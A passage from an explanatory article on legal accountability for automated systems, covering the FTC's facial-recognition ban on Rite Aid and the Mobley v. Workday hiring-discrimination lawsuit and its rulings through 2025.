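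The order banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. It also required the company to delete the images it had collected and any models or algorithms built from them. This goes further than most corrections companies have made on their own, which left old data and models in place. But Rite Aid had stopped using the system more than three years earlier, and the order gave the wrongly accused customers no compensation. The company went bankrupt for a second time in May 2025 and closed its last stores that October, so the ban now has little practical effect on it and serves mainly as a warning to other shops. Levine, who led the FTC's consumer-protection bureau when it brought the case, now runs the New York department responsible for Local Law 144.

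People whom a system has already harmed can sue for compensation. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used its screening tools and had been rejected every time. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he had applied. Workday denies that its tools discriminate and argues that its customers control their own hiring.

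In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed much of the case to proceed. It accepted that a software provider could be liable as an agent of the employers if they had delegated part of the work of rejecting and advancing candidates to its tools. The ruling matters for any provider whose contracts leave legal responsibility with the customer.

In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for the age claims to proceed as a collective action. Other applicants aged 40 or over could join if Workday's tools had screened them since September 2020. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during that period. In July the court also included people screened by HiredScore, a product Workday had bought after Mobley sued. None of these rulings decided whether the tools discriminate. To show that they do, the applicants will need evidence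 that most of New York's published audits lack, including the cut-offs employers actually used, which people each tool rejected, and how old those people were.
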